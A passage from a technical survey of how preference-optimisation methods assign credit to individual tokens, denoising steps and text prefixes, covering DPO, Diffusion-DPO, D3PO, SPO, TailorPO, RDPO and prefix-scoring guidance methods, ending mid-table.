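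| Base model | Best of several: DPO | Best of several: prefix values | Finding errors: DPO | Finding errors: prefix values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 26.3 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 7.7 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 19.9 | 20.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

(The figures for choosing solutions are percentages correct. Those for finding errors are F1 scores, which combine accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, with a maximum of 100.)

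DPO comes within two points of the alternative at choosing whole solutions but trails by 3 to 11 points at finding the faulty step. This is roughly what we would expect if training fixes a solution's total score but only loosely constrains how that score is divided among tokens. However, the ProcessBench solutions have a different format from the training data, so part of the deficit may come from the sensitivity to wording that Razin and colleagues found. Finding a single faulty token is presumably harder than finding a faulty step, because errors in the scores of a step's many tokens can offset one another.

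*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports a result that fits the theory poorly. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO had an average F1 of 43.2 on ProcessBench. When the scores were computed without the reference model, using only the trained model's log-probabilities, the average F1 was 42.8, and F1 on the two hardest of the four groups of problems was 6 to 10 points higher. The derivation needs the reference model, since without it the scores are no longer soft advantages. The small drop in the average suggests that the scores may detect errors largely because wrong steps are improbable text.

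## Denoising steps in diffusion models

DPO needs the probability of a finished output, which is hard to calculate for a picture. Diffusion-DPO, introduced by Bram Wallace and co-authors, avoids this calculation by turning a preference between two pictures into a preference between two denoising paths. The resulting loss compares single denoising steps. Several stages of the derivation, which Lai and colleagues set out, replace the problem with a slightly different one.

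### From pictures to paths

A path $x_{0:T}=(x_T,\dots,x_0)$ runs from the starting noise $x_T$ to the finished picture $x_0$. Give each path a reward $R(c,x_{0:T})$, which may simply be the score of the picture, and penalise the distance between the new model's distribution over paths and the reference model's. The solution has the same form as for whole answers:

$$\pi^*(x_{0:T}\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,e^{R(c,x_{0:T})/\beta}$$

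Solving for $R$ again gives a log-ratio plus a constant that cancels between two paths for the same prompt. The log-ratio of a path is a sum over its steps, so we can define the margin of one step as

$$\Delta_t=\log\frac{\pi(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}-\log\frac{\pi(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}$$

If both models draw their starting noise from the same distribution, the loss for a pair of paths is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\sum_t\Delta_t\big)$.

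The dataset contains only the two pictures, not the denoising paths that led to them. In the strict version of the loss, the reward of a picture is an average over all the paths by which the current model could have reached it. Sampling those paths takes a lot of computation, because the sampler must end at a given picture and the distribution of paths changes with every update to the model.

To get around this, the derivation first applies Jensen's inequality. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses, so training can sample one pair of paths at a time and minimise an upper bound. The derivation then takes the paths from the noising process, which adds noise to the finished picture.

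Each denoising step is a draw from a Gaussian, so its log-ratio depends on how well the two models predict the added noise $\epsilon$. Write the new model's squared error minus the reference model's as

$$e_t(x)=\|\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2-\|\hat\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2$$

With one random step $t$ per pair, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\lambda_t\big(e_t(x^w)-e_t(x^l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

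where $\lambda_t>0$ depends on the amount of noise at that step. Training makes the model better at removing noise from the preferred picture, relative to the reference model, and worse at removing it from the other.

Lai and colleagues' last formula has no log-sigmoid and minimises the weighted difference $e_t(x^w)-e_t(x^l)$ directly. This is simpler, but a pair that the model already ranks correctly still contributes to the gradient at full strength, and the loss can fall without limit as the predictions for the rejected picture get worse.

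### Noise as a stand-in for the true path

Lai and colleagues substitute the noising process for the model's own denoising process without arguing for it. The substitution would be exact if the model reversed the noising perfectly, because its paths to a given picture would then have the same distribution as the noising paths from that picture. A well-trained reference model probably comes close for pictures like those it was trained on. The match gets worse as fine-tuning moves the model away from the reference, and worse still for pictures that other models made. Pick-a-Pic, the usual source of comparisons, contains pictures from several models.

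So Diffusion-DPO doesn't rank the unfinished states that the generator actually passed through. It ranks noisy copies of the winner against noisy copies of the loser. Both copies receive the same noise, which means that they differ only by a shrunken version of the difference between the two pictures:

$$x^w_t-x^l_t=\alpha_t\,(x^w_0-x^l_0)$$

Every step formally inherits the label, but the factor $\alpha_t$ falls towards zero as the noise grows. At the noisiest steps the two copies are almost identical, and so are the model's errors on them, so the model learns very little from the label unless $\lambda_t$ is large enough to compensate.

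### One step at a time

The move from a whole path to one random step uses Jensen's inequality again. The sum of the margins equals the average of $T\Delta_t$ over the steps, so

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\Big)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log\sigma\big(\beta T\Delta_t\big)$$

The per-step bound can be much larger than the path loss. For example, if a path has two steps whose margins, after multiplication by $\beta$, are +2 and −1, the total is +1 and the path loss is $-\log\sigma(1)\approx0.31$. The per-step bound doubles the margins to +4 and −2 and averages their losses, 0.02 and 2.13, to give about 1.07.

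The two losses also have different gradients. Both increase the margins, but the path loss has a gradient of magnitude 0.27 on each, while the bound has 0.02 on the first and 0.88 on the second. Nearly all of the bound's gradient therefore goes to a step that the path loss allows.

The two sides are equal only when every step has the same margin. With margins of 0.5 and 0.5, both are 0.31. For a given total, the bound is lowest when credit is spread evenly over the path, which is where label inheritance enters the derivation. The bound is still sound for whole paths, since driving it close to zero also drives the path loss close to zero. But it penalises any division of credit in which the winner did worse at some step and made up for it at another.

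### When the value of the starting noise cancels

The formula for the optimal path distribution has a consequence that is easy to miss. It changes how often each starting noise occurs, in proportion to $e^{V_\beta(x_T)/\beta}$, where $V_\beta(x_T)$ is the soft value of that noise. A real generator can't do this, because it always draws $x_T$ from the same Gaussian. If the starting distribution is fixed and only the finished picture has a reward, the optimal steps satisfy

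$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}=r(c,x_0)-V_\beta(x_T)$$

When two pictures come from different starting noises, the difference between their log-ratios depends on both the difference in reward and the difference in soft value between those noises. The soft-value term cancels if both paths start from the same noise, which corresponds to the requirement that two texts answer the same prompt. Diffusion-DPO nearly meets the same-start condition by adding the same noise to both pictures.

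Even with exact rewards, the term remains when training uses many different starting noises. Suppose there are two equally likely starting noises. The first leads to a good picture 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent of the time, so the reference model produces good pictures half the time. Good pictures score 1, bad ones score 0, and $\beta=1$. Reweighting the finished pictures would raise the share of good ones to 73 per cent. If the starting noises stay equally likely, the optimal steps raise the two rates to 96 and 23 per cent, and the overall share is only 60 per cent.

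Adjoint Matching, a fine-tuning method for flow and diffusion models from 2024, removes this distortion with a memoryless noise schedule. The sampler adds so much fresh noise early on that the finished picture no longer depends on the starting noise. Every starting noise then leads to the same distribution of pictures and has the same soft value, which cancels like any other constant. For a flow model whose noisy image at time $s$ is $s$ times the picture plus $1-s$ times the noise, the schedule is

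$$\sigma(s)=\sqrt{\frac{2(1-s)}{s}}$$

This is unboundedly large at the start and zero at the end. A matching correction to the sampler's direction of movement keeps the distribution of noisy images unchanged at each moment. In the example, both starting noises would lead to good pictures half the time, and fine-tuning would raise both rates to 73 per cent. A deterministic sampler is the opposite extreme, with each starting noise leading to exactly one picture, so $V_\beta(x_T)=r(c,x_0)$ and the right-hand side of the equation is zero for every path.

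A memoryless schedule removes only the starting noise's influence on the finished image. Half-finished images still influence the result, so their values don't cancel in a comparison between two paths that pass through different ones.

### D3PO and the assumption about every step

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, reach a similar loss by another route. In their method, D3PO, the current model generates two pictures from the same starting noise in 20 steps, a person picks the better one, and training applies the DPO loss to each pair of corresponding steps:

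$$\mathcal{L}_t=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_t)\big]$$

The noisy images come from real generation paths, not from adding noise to finished pictures. The practical reason for working step by step is to save memory, since an update through the whole path would need more than 100 gigabytes by the paper's estimate.

Their argument starts from the optimal Q-value of a step and derives $\pi^*=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Q^*/\beta}$. This omits the normalising factor, so the log-ratio appears to equal $Q^*/\beta$ when it should equal the Q-value minus the soft value of the current state, divided by $\beta$. The missing soft values cancel at the first step, where both paths are in the same state, but not at later steps, where the states differ.

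To train on those later steps, D3PO needs a ranking of unfinished images, which people can't readily provide. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that if a person prefers one path, "any state-action pair of the segment is better than the other segment". They compare this to game-playing programs that give every move a reward of 1 if the game was won and −1 if it was lost. The assumption multiplies the training data by the number of steps.

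They also give an error bound, but for a different approximation. People judge the reward that a path actually obtained, while the formula uses the expected reward, $Q^*$. Suppose that the obtained reward is normally distributed around $Q^*$ with variance $\sigma^2$, that Q-values lie between $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$, and that $\xi=e^{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}}$. The two predicted preference probabilities then differ, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by less than

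$$\frac{(\xi^2+1)(e^{\sigma^2}-1)}{16\,\xi\,\delta}$$

Let the Q-values span a range of 1 and let $\delta=0.05$. If $\sigma^2=0.01$, the bound is about 0.04, which is informative. If $\sigma^2=1$, it is about 6.6, which is uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The bound becomes useless once $\sigma^2$ exceeds about 0.23.

The proof also misapplies Chebyshev's inequality, dividing the variance by the size of the deviation instead of its square. Correcting this replaces the bound by its square root, which gives 0.20 in the informative case. The proof also treats the average of a ratio as a ratio of averages, but the two aren't equal in general. In any case, the variance is small only near the end of denoising, when little randomness remains and the finished picture is already a fair guide to the unfinished one. D3PO most needs support at the earlier steps, where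 the bound is weakest.

### Why a false assumption can still help

D3PO still works fairly well. In the largest test with human feedback, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open image generator, for 10 rounds, each with 4,000 prompts and two pictures per prompt. Five raters judged which model's picture best matched each of 300 prompts. D3PO received 55.7 per cent of the preferences, compared with 14.7 per cent for the model without fine-tuning, 18.7 per cent for a method that weights training pictures by a learned reward, and 11 per cent for ordinary training on the preferred pictures. Raters apparently chose among four pictures, since the shares add up to about 100. In separate tests with automatic scores, D3PO used only which picture scored higher and did about as well as methods that used the scores themselves.

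These results show that the whole procedure helps, but they don't show that the assumption is true, because none of the comparisons changes only the labels of the intermediate steps.

A likely explanation is averaging. Suppose the label follows the layout in 80 per cent of pairs and the detail in the other 20 per cent, and the quality of the detail is unrelated to that of the layout. The picture with the better detail then wins $0.8\times0.5+0.2=60$ per cent of the time. At a late step that affects only detail, 40 per cent of the labels are wrong, but the average label is right, and the per-step loss is minimized at a margin of $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.4$ in the correct direction. The wrong labels slow training without reversing it, much as undeserved credit adds noise to policy gradients without biasing them. D3PO also generates new pictures in every round, so its mistakes don't accumulate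 on one fixed set of images.

Averaging can't correct a systematic error. Suppose layout decides 80 per cent of comparisons and detail decides the other 20. If the picture with the better layout has the worse detail in 70 per cent of pairs, the picture with the better detail wins only $0.8\times0.3+0.2=44$ per cent of the time. More data would then train the late steps to produce worse detail.

### The case against inherited labels

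Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, object that the value of unfinished images can't be inferred from the one finished picture they led to. Using two reward models, they show pairs of paths in which the estimated ranking of the noisy images is the opposite of the ranking of the finished pictures. They don't report how often this happens, so the examples establish only that reversals occur.

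Their other objection concerns the direction of the update. Let $\mu(x_t)$ be the centre of the Gaussian from which the model draws the next image. If a change in the model's parameters moves the centres for both paths in about the same way, the D3PO update pushes them in the direction

$$(x^w_{t-1}-x^l_{t-1})+\big(\mu(x^l_t)-\mu(x^w_t)\big)$$

The first bracket points from the loser to the winner, but the second points towards the loser and can be larger. In a one-pixel example, the winner's centre is 5 and it lands on 4.8, while the loser's centre is 2 and it lands on 2.1. The push is $(4.8-2.1)-(5-2)=2.7-3=-0.3$, which moves the model's predictions down towards the loser.

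This is a real effect, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. We can also read the −0.3 as the winner's random deviation from its centre, −0.2, minus the loser's, +0.1. A learner should reinforce the deviation that preceded a win if that deviation helped to cause the win. The weakness is that it may not have helped. The label reflects everything that differed between two complete paths, but D3PO applies it to one small deviation at each step.

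Liang and colleagues make the argument about layout and detail that the picture of the cat and the dog illustrated earlier. In one of their other examples, for the prompt "a brown purse abandoned on a green bench", the preferred picture matches the prompt better but has visible flaws beside the purse. They also say that correct labels at every step wouldn't be enough, because two independent paths soon have completely different layouts, and a model that compares them can hardly detect details such as the texture of the fur.

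### Pairs that branch from one state

Both groups propose comparing images that share a history. Liang and colleagues' method, SPO, draws four possible next images from the same noisy image, scores them with a preference model, and uses the best and worst as the training pair. It then continues from one of the four, chosen at random. Ren and colleagues' method, TailorPO, draws two candidates and always continues from the better one. Because the paired images have the same starting point, their two centres are equal, so the second bracket in the formula is zero and the push points from the loser to the winner. The soft value of the shared starting point also cancels.

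Branching also limits the difference within each pair to the effect of one step, which can be too small for a useful comparison. For SDXL, a stronger image generator, Liang and colleagues found the candidates too similar after a single step, so they ran each one for four steps before comparing them.

SPO raised SDXL's score on an automatic aesthetic measure from 5.95 to 6.36, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 6.02. In a study with ten people and 300 prompts, SPO's pictures beat Diffusion-DPO's on visual appeal in 58 per cent of comparisons. SPO also used about 5 per cent of Diffusion-DPO's computing time. But on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions, Diffusion-DPO scored 59.6, SPO 55.2 and the model without fine-tuning 53.4. Inherited labels evidently carry useful information about layout, as one would expect if people's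 overall preferences depend heavily on it.

The noisiest steps are the hardest to judge, and SPO skips the noisiest quarter of the process. When Liang and colleagues included those steps, Stable Diffusion v1.5 had an aesthetic score of 5.11, compared with 5.89 when they left them out and 5.37 without fine-tuning. Starting the next step from the best candidate instead of a random one lowered the score even more, to 3.96. TailorPO continues from the better candidate without a similar drop, perhaps because it draws only two candidates and trains on only 5 of the 20 steps.

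### Scoring an unfinished picture

Branching creates a new problem, because something has to rank the candidates. Ordinary reward models have seen only clean pictures. TailorPO therefore applies the reward model to the predicted clean image $\hat x_0(x_t)$, the network's best guess at the finished picture. It treats the result as the value of the noisy image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x_0)\mid x_t\big]\approx r\big(c,\hat x_0(x_t)\big)$$

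The left side averages the scores of the possible pictures, while the right side scores their average, since the best guess is an average. The two agree if the score is a linear function of the pixels or if only one finished picture is possible. Otherwise they can differ, and can even rank noisy images differently. Suppose one noisy image will certainly become a decent picture that scores 6. Another is equally likely to become a cat facing left or a cat facing right, either of which would score 8. The average of the two cats is a blur that might score 4, so the approximation ranks the better noisy image lower.

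Ren and colleagues measured the error by finishing each noisy image 100 times. With 12 of the 20 steps left, the estimated aesthetic score was off by 5.5 per cent on average, and with 4 steps left by 1.3 per cent. After long fine-tuning, the error with 12 steps left rose to 13 per cent. For a reward that favours images that compress to small files, the error with 12 steps left was 23 per cent even before fine-tuning. They argue that the method needs only the correct order, not accurate scores. Two candidates from the same state probably share much of the error, but they also differ very little in value, so a small remaining error could reverse their order. The measurements don't cover the two noisiest steps that TailorPO trains on, with 16 and 20 steps left, where the blur is worst.

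Another solution is to train a reward model on noisy images. In 2025, Tao Zhang and co-authors introduced the latent reward model (LRM), which is built from a diffusion model and so is already trained on noisy images. *DRM*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, develops the idea on a larger scale. It removes the last three layers of the generator SD3.5-Medium and adds a part that outputs a score. For training, it adds noise to both pictures of a labelled pair and applies the Bradley–Terry loss, using the label of the clean pictures. SPO's preference model is trained the same way.

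These models therefore still inherit their labels. As with text prefixes, a large number of inherited labels average out to the win chance, here with ideal denoising as the continuation policy, so inheriting them need not bring back the original assumption. It remains uncertain whether one score per image can represent this win chance, and whether the generator finishes its images the way the dataset suggests.

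On one test set, the DRM predicted people's choices correctly 74 per cent of the time for clean pictures, 73 per cent at timestep 500, and 65 per cent at timestep 750. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because noise makes the result uncertain even for a perfect judge.

### Rewards for single steps

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used these scores for reinforcement learning. The standard method, GRPO, generates a group of pictures for each prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score, divides by the standard deviation, and applies the result to every denoising step that produced the picture. Their version, Step-GRPO, draws several candidates from one noisy image and does the same calculation with the candidates' scores, so each step receives its own credit.

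| Training of SD3.5-Medium | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 16.76 | 8.95 |
| GRPO with the DRM's score for the finished picture | 1.14 | 16.95 | 10.07 |
| Step-GRPO with the DRM's score at each step | 1.17 | 17.04 | 10.28 |

(The columns are three automatic measures of how much people would like the pictures.)

Step-GRPO also converged in about 3.5 times less computing time. Its gain in final scores is modest compared with the gain from GRPO itself. Because Step-GRPO changes both the rewards and the grouping, the table can't show which change helped.

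If the scores were true values, subtracting the candidates' average would estimate the advantage, and advantages add up correctly over a path. After dividing by the standard deviation, they no longer do. Two candidates scoring 5.01 and 4.99 receive the same credit as two scoring 8 and 2, so a step that hardly matters can count as much as a decisive one.

*Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks* (Wu, Huang and colleagues) argues that the score of the predicted clean image reflects the entire path so far, so the proper reward for a step is the change in this score from one noisy image to the next. This is a correct way to divide credit among steps. But RDPO, the paper's DPO method that uses this reward, compares two candidates from the same noisy image. The score to subtract is the same for both, so subtracting it can't change which candidate ranks higher.

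RDPO's other change is a penalty that applies whenever the rejected candidate's step becomes more likely than under the reference model. The DPO loss depends only on how much more the preferred step's probability has risen than the rejected step's, so it can fall even while the rejected step becomes more likely. Wu and colleagues observed rejected steps becoming more likely throughout D3PO training with three different reward signals.

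The following scores come from Ren and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on prompts about animals and evaluated the results with the same automatic aesthetic score.

| Method | How it ranks the two steps | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 5.79 |
| D3PO | By the finished pictures | 6.46 |
| SPO | By a preference model for noisy images | 5.89 |
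| TailorPO | By the predicted clean image | 6.66 |
| RDPO without the penalty | By the change in the predicted image's score | 7.28 |
| D3PO with the penalty | By the finished pictures | 7.33 |
| RDPO | By the change in the predicted image's score | 7.80 |

(SPO trains on its own preference model, not on the aesthetic score, which probably puts it at a disadvantage here.)

The penalty accounts for more of the improvement than better labels do. D3PO with the penalty scores higher than TailorPO, even though it keeps its inherited labels. Ren and colleagues also found that ranking each step separately scored only 6.40, no better than D3PO's 6.46 in their main comparison. The score reached 6.69 only when both candidates also started from the same noisy image. So the false assumption about labels may not have been D3PO's largest weakness.

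The lead of RDPO without the penalty is harder to explain, because this version should rank candidates in the same order as the predicted image's score. Its code builds on a variant of TailorPO that scored 6.96, in which the reward model's gradient nudges the better candidate towards a higher score. The remaining gap of 0.32 over that variant must come from another difference in the set-up or from chance. Results on unfamiliar prompts also differ between the two papers. Training on animals with D3PO raised the aesthetic score for more complex prompts from 5.69 to 6.14 in one paper and lowered it from 5.28 to 5.20 in the other.

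Discounting is a simpler fix, and it keeps the inherited labels. In 2024, Shentao Yang, Tianqi Chen and Mingyuan Zhou proposed a discounted version of DPO that gives early denoising steps more weight than late ones. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the last of 20 steps would count about a seventh as much as the first. This makes sense if the labels mostly reflect layout, because the steps that form the layout then get the most weight. It would be the wrong choice for improving detail, and SPO gets its best results by ignoring the earliest steps. Discounting also stops the intermediate values from canceling, as unequal token weights do.

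### Exploiting the score of a noisy image

Most of the scores in these comparisons come from the same kind of reward model that supplied the training signal, so part of the improvement may be reward exploitation. In a clear example from Ren and colleagues, the reward was the negative of the file size, and D3PO, TailorPO and the reinforcement learning method of Black and colleagues all learned to produce animals on blank backgrounds. TailorPO increased this reward the most, from −105.5 to −6.7.

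Scoring predicted clean images gives diffusion models another way to raise the score without improving the finished picture. Early predictions are blurry, and blurry images compress well whatever they later become, so a step can score better on compressibility by making the prediction smoother. Any reward model that gives smooth images higher scores has the same weakness. Scoring noisy images directly avoids the blur, but it requires using the reward model at noise levels where it is less reliable.

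Longer training makes such problems more visible. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of training samples from 10,000 to 30,000, the rewards of D3PO and SPO collapsed, while RDPO's continued to rise. But a rising reward doesn't rule out exploitation, and they didn't report human ratings.

### Discrete diffusion

Diffusion can also generate text and other sequences of symbols. In the most common version, noising replaces tokens with a blank symbol, and the model starts from a row of blanks and fills in a few at each step. Every path for a prompt begins in the same state, so the value of the starting state always cancels. Unlike ordinary text prefixes, the intermediate states can have gaps anywhere, and the model can reach the same finished text by filling in the blanks in many orders.

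Stepwise decomposition divides the training problem without ranking any of these partial texts. In the optimal model for a penalised outcome reward, the distribution of finished texts given a partial text $x_t$ is

$$\pi^*(x_0\mid x_t,c)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid x_t,c)\,e^{(r(c,x_0)-V_\beta(x_t))/\beta}$$

This follows from summing the path formula over all paths from $x_t$ to $x_0$. The soft value $V_\beta(x_t)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. A developer can therefore take a partial text, let the reference model finish it several times, weight each result by $e^{r/\beta}$, and train the model to predict the weighted results. Label inheritance isn't necessary because the reward applies only to finished texts, and all the texts in one comparison start from the same partial text. The same equation holds for noisy images.

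Preference pairs fit this scheme less well than numerical rewards do. Two answers from a dataset can complete the same partial text only if they match at every position already filled in, and independent answers rarely match in many positions. The prediction is also approximate, because these models usually predict each blank separately. If the good completions of a sentence are "hot tea" and "iced coffee", a model that fills both blanks at once can learn that all four words are likely and still write "iced tea" or "hot coffee" half the time.

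## Scoring text prefixes and reasoning steps

Prefix scores let a developer steer a language model without retraining it. At each position, the model proposes its most likely next tokens, a second network scores the prefix that each of them would create, and the program picks or draws a token according to

$$\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_{t-1})+w\,S(s_t)$$

where $S$ is the prefix score and $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. The convenient choice for $S$ is an ordinary reward model, which has only learned to score finished answers. ARGS, a method from 2024, works this way.

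### Reward models trained only on finished answers

Rashid and colleagues proved in 2024 that this training leaves the prefix scores undetermined. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the scores of finished answers, so a network can give any score to any unfinished prefix and still reach the lowest possible loss. These arbitrary scores are the potential described earlier. In their example, every unfinished prefix scores zero and the last token brings the full reward. The guided model then behaves exactly like the unguided one until the last token, when there is hardly anything left to decide. The same scores would be sound as rewards in reinforcement learning, which uses the total for a whole answer, but guidance needs a useful ranking at every token. A network could also fit the data perfectly while scoring bad openings above good ones, in which case guidance would do harm.

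The theorem concerns what the loss permits, and real networks may score prefixes much better than that. A reward model uses the same weights for a prefix as for a complete answer, and a rude opening looks a lot like a short rude answer. How well training on complete answers carries over to prefixes has to be measured.

Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, measured how closely scores of partial answers match scores of finished ones. Their method, AdaSearch, generates text in blocks of 32 tokens. The scorer is a small reward model trained on general preference data, although the paper calls it a process reward model. On 50 prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless dialogue, the correlation with the final score was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's rank correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.84. Ties aside, this means that the first-block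 score ordered about 71 per cent of pairs the same way as the final score, and the third-block score about 92 per cent.

The later figures are partly a result of overlap, since answers had at most 128 tokens and three blocks contain at least three quarters of the text. The description also doesn't specify whether the correlations were calculated among answers to the same prompt or across all 50 prompts. Mixing prompts would inflate the correlations, because some prompts lead to high scores whatever the answer.

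Still, a weak early score can be useful. The candidates' scores vary most in the first block, and their variance falls by more than 75 per cent by the fourth. AdaSearch therefore draws more candidates early, for instance 64, 32, 16 and 8 for the four blocks, and keeps the best one in each block. With Llama 3.1 8B, its answers beat the unguided model's in 78 per cent of comparisons, averaged over three such schedules. With the same compute, choosing the best of 30 complete answers won 69 per cent, and schedules that drew more candidates late won 72 per cent.

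Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, argue that where the text is cut matters most. Their method, CARDS, ends a segment just before a token the language model is very uncertain about, because such tokens tend to begin a new unit of meaning. It then keeps the segment or draws another, depending on the reward model's score. In their tests on dialogue data, scores at these cuts were more accurate than scores at the ends of fixed-length segments, and correlated more closely with the final score. The accuracy test apparently uses the finished answer's label as the correct label for its prefix, so it assumes label inheritance.

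The CARDS paper concludes that a reward model approximates the value under the base model at the end of each segment. One of its findings counts against this. Longer prefixes score higher on average, but when the base model writes the text, the average true value is the same at every prefix length and equals the average reward of the finished answers. CARDS compensates by raising its threshold for keeping a segment as the text grows. The rise in scores also does no harm when all the candidates have the same length.

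A correlation with the final score shows only that a reward model is consistent with itself. In a small test by Rashid and colleagues, two people saw pairs of truncated summaries and chose the more promising one. The reward model's preferences matched theirs 50 per cent of the time when the summaries stopped at a quarter of their length, 43 per cent at half, 50 per cent at three quarters, and 80 per cent at full length. The model appears to do no better than chance until the summary is complete, but there were only ten examples at each length, minus ties, so the test could easily miss moderate agreement.

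### Four targets for a prefix scorer

A developer who doesn't want to depend on generalisation can train the scorer on prefixes. The methods for doing so aim at different quantities.

PARGS, the method that Rashid and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses label inheritance. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss at every prefix length $i$, with the label of the finished pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(S(y^w_{\le i})-S(y^l_{\le i})\big)\big]$$

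Their Lemma 2 identifies the result. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network,

$$\sigma\big(S(s)-S(s')\big)=P_{\text{data}}\big(y\succ y'\mid s,s'\big)$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are answers in the dataset that begin with $s$ and $s'$. The proof is short. The loss is a cross-entropy, which is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual frequency. So the scores express the win chance, and the continuation policy is whoever wrote the answers in the dataset.

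The phrase "sufficiently flexible" includes an unstated assumption that one score per prefix can represent the preferences. Such scores can't reproduce a cycle like the one among the earlier prefixes C, D and E, and the best fit gives all three the same score.

Guidance with these scores also does not reproduce the optimal fine-tuned model. Rashid and colleagues show that the resulting next-token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two optimal policies, one for prefixes of length $i$ and the other for length $i-1$. These two policies generally do not belong to a single policy for finished answers. Matching the fine-tuned model exactly would require the soft value, which involves a sum over exponentially many completions.

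Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, use regression. Their method, RAD, starts from texts with a label $\hat r$ between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity rating, and trains the scorer to predict that label from every prefix. For a text of $T$ tokens the loss is

$$\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}t\,\big(S(s_t)-\hat r\big)^2}{T(T+1)/2}$$

A squared error is lowest at the average, so the score of a prefix approaches the average label of the training texts that begin with it. This is an ordinary value, with the authors of those texts as the continuation policy. (Rashid and colleagues list RAD among the methods that learn only from finished text, but its loss covers every prefix, so their theorem doesn't apply to it.)

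The weights make errors on later prefixes more costly, but they also give short texts more influence on the average. Suppose that a ten-token opening leads equally often to a toxic text of 20 tokens and a harmless one of 40. The weights within each text add up to 1, so at that opening the short text counts 3.9 times as much as the long one. The scorer therefore learns to give the opening a toxicity score of 0.80 instead of 0.5.

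In Deng and Raffel's experiments, a scorer built from GPT-2 Small guided the larger GPT-2 Large. They drew 25 continuations of each prompt and recorded the toxicity of the most toxic one. Averaged over prompts, this score was lower for RAD than for any other method they compared, including several that retrain the model. But toxicity is a favourable case for scoring prefixes, because the continuations had at most 20 tokens and an insult in the prefix remains in the finished text, like the forbidden letter "e" in the earlier example.

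Controlled Decoding, which Sidharth Mudgal and co-authors introduced in 2024, estimates a value under a different continuation policy. The base model completes each prefix, an ordinary reward model scores the completions, and a prefix scorer learns to predict those scores. The scorer's predictions therefore fit the model that will write the rest of the text, at least before guidance changes that model's behaviour. A new base model requires new completions and a new scorer.

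In 2025, Rashid and colleagues rejected both label inheritance and Controlled Decoding in favour of the best reachable completion. Searching all completions is impossible, so their method, FaRMA, imposes a condition on neighbouring prefixes:

$$S(s_t)=\max_{y_{t+1}}S(s_{t+1})$$

Applying the condition repeatedly gives each prefix the score of the best finished answer it can lead to. The network outputs scores for all possible next tokens at once, so finding the maximum takes little compute. Training alternates between the Bradley–Terry loss on finished answers and a squared penalty for violating the condition.

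With unlimited data, no prefix can then score higher than a prefix of the best answer. But prefixes can tie, and in open-ended writing many would, because almost any opening can still lead to an excellent answer. Exact best-completion scores would therefore barely distinguish early prefixes, so any early guidance from FaRMA probably depends on the network's approximations. Taking the maximum also favours overestimates. If 50,000 tokens had the same true score, and the network's errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate would be about 0.4 too high. Training would then pass that error back to earlier prefixes.

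These targets would differ even with perfect training. Suppose that when people begin an answer with opening P, 40 per cent of the finished answers are worth 9 and the rest are worth 3. When the base model continues from P, only 20 per cent are worth 9. Opening Q always leads to an answer worth 5. If the better answer wins every comparison, the four methods learn the following.

| Method | Quantity | P | Q | Prefers |
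|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARGS | Chance of winning, as people finish the answers | 0.4 | 0.6 | Q |
| RAD | Average reward, as people finish the answers | 5.4 | 5 | P |
| Controlled Decoding | Average reward, as the base model finishes them | 4.2 | 5 | Q |
| FaRMA | Best reachable reward | 9 | 5 | P |

(The RAD row assumes finished answers of equal length and ignores its usual scale from 0 to 1.)

None of the four scorers has made an error. PARGS and Controlled Decoding both rank Q higher, PARGS because it does not account for the size of a win, and Controlled Decoding because it relies on a weaker writer.

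### Head-to-head results

Both papers by Rashid and colleagues compare guided methods with a frozen language model, using a separate reward model to score the finished answers. The columns below come from different language models and reward scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Summaries (2024) | UltraFeedback (2024) | Summaries (2025) | Dialogue (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
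| No guidance | −0.11 | −0.18 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | 0.01 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −0.04 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
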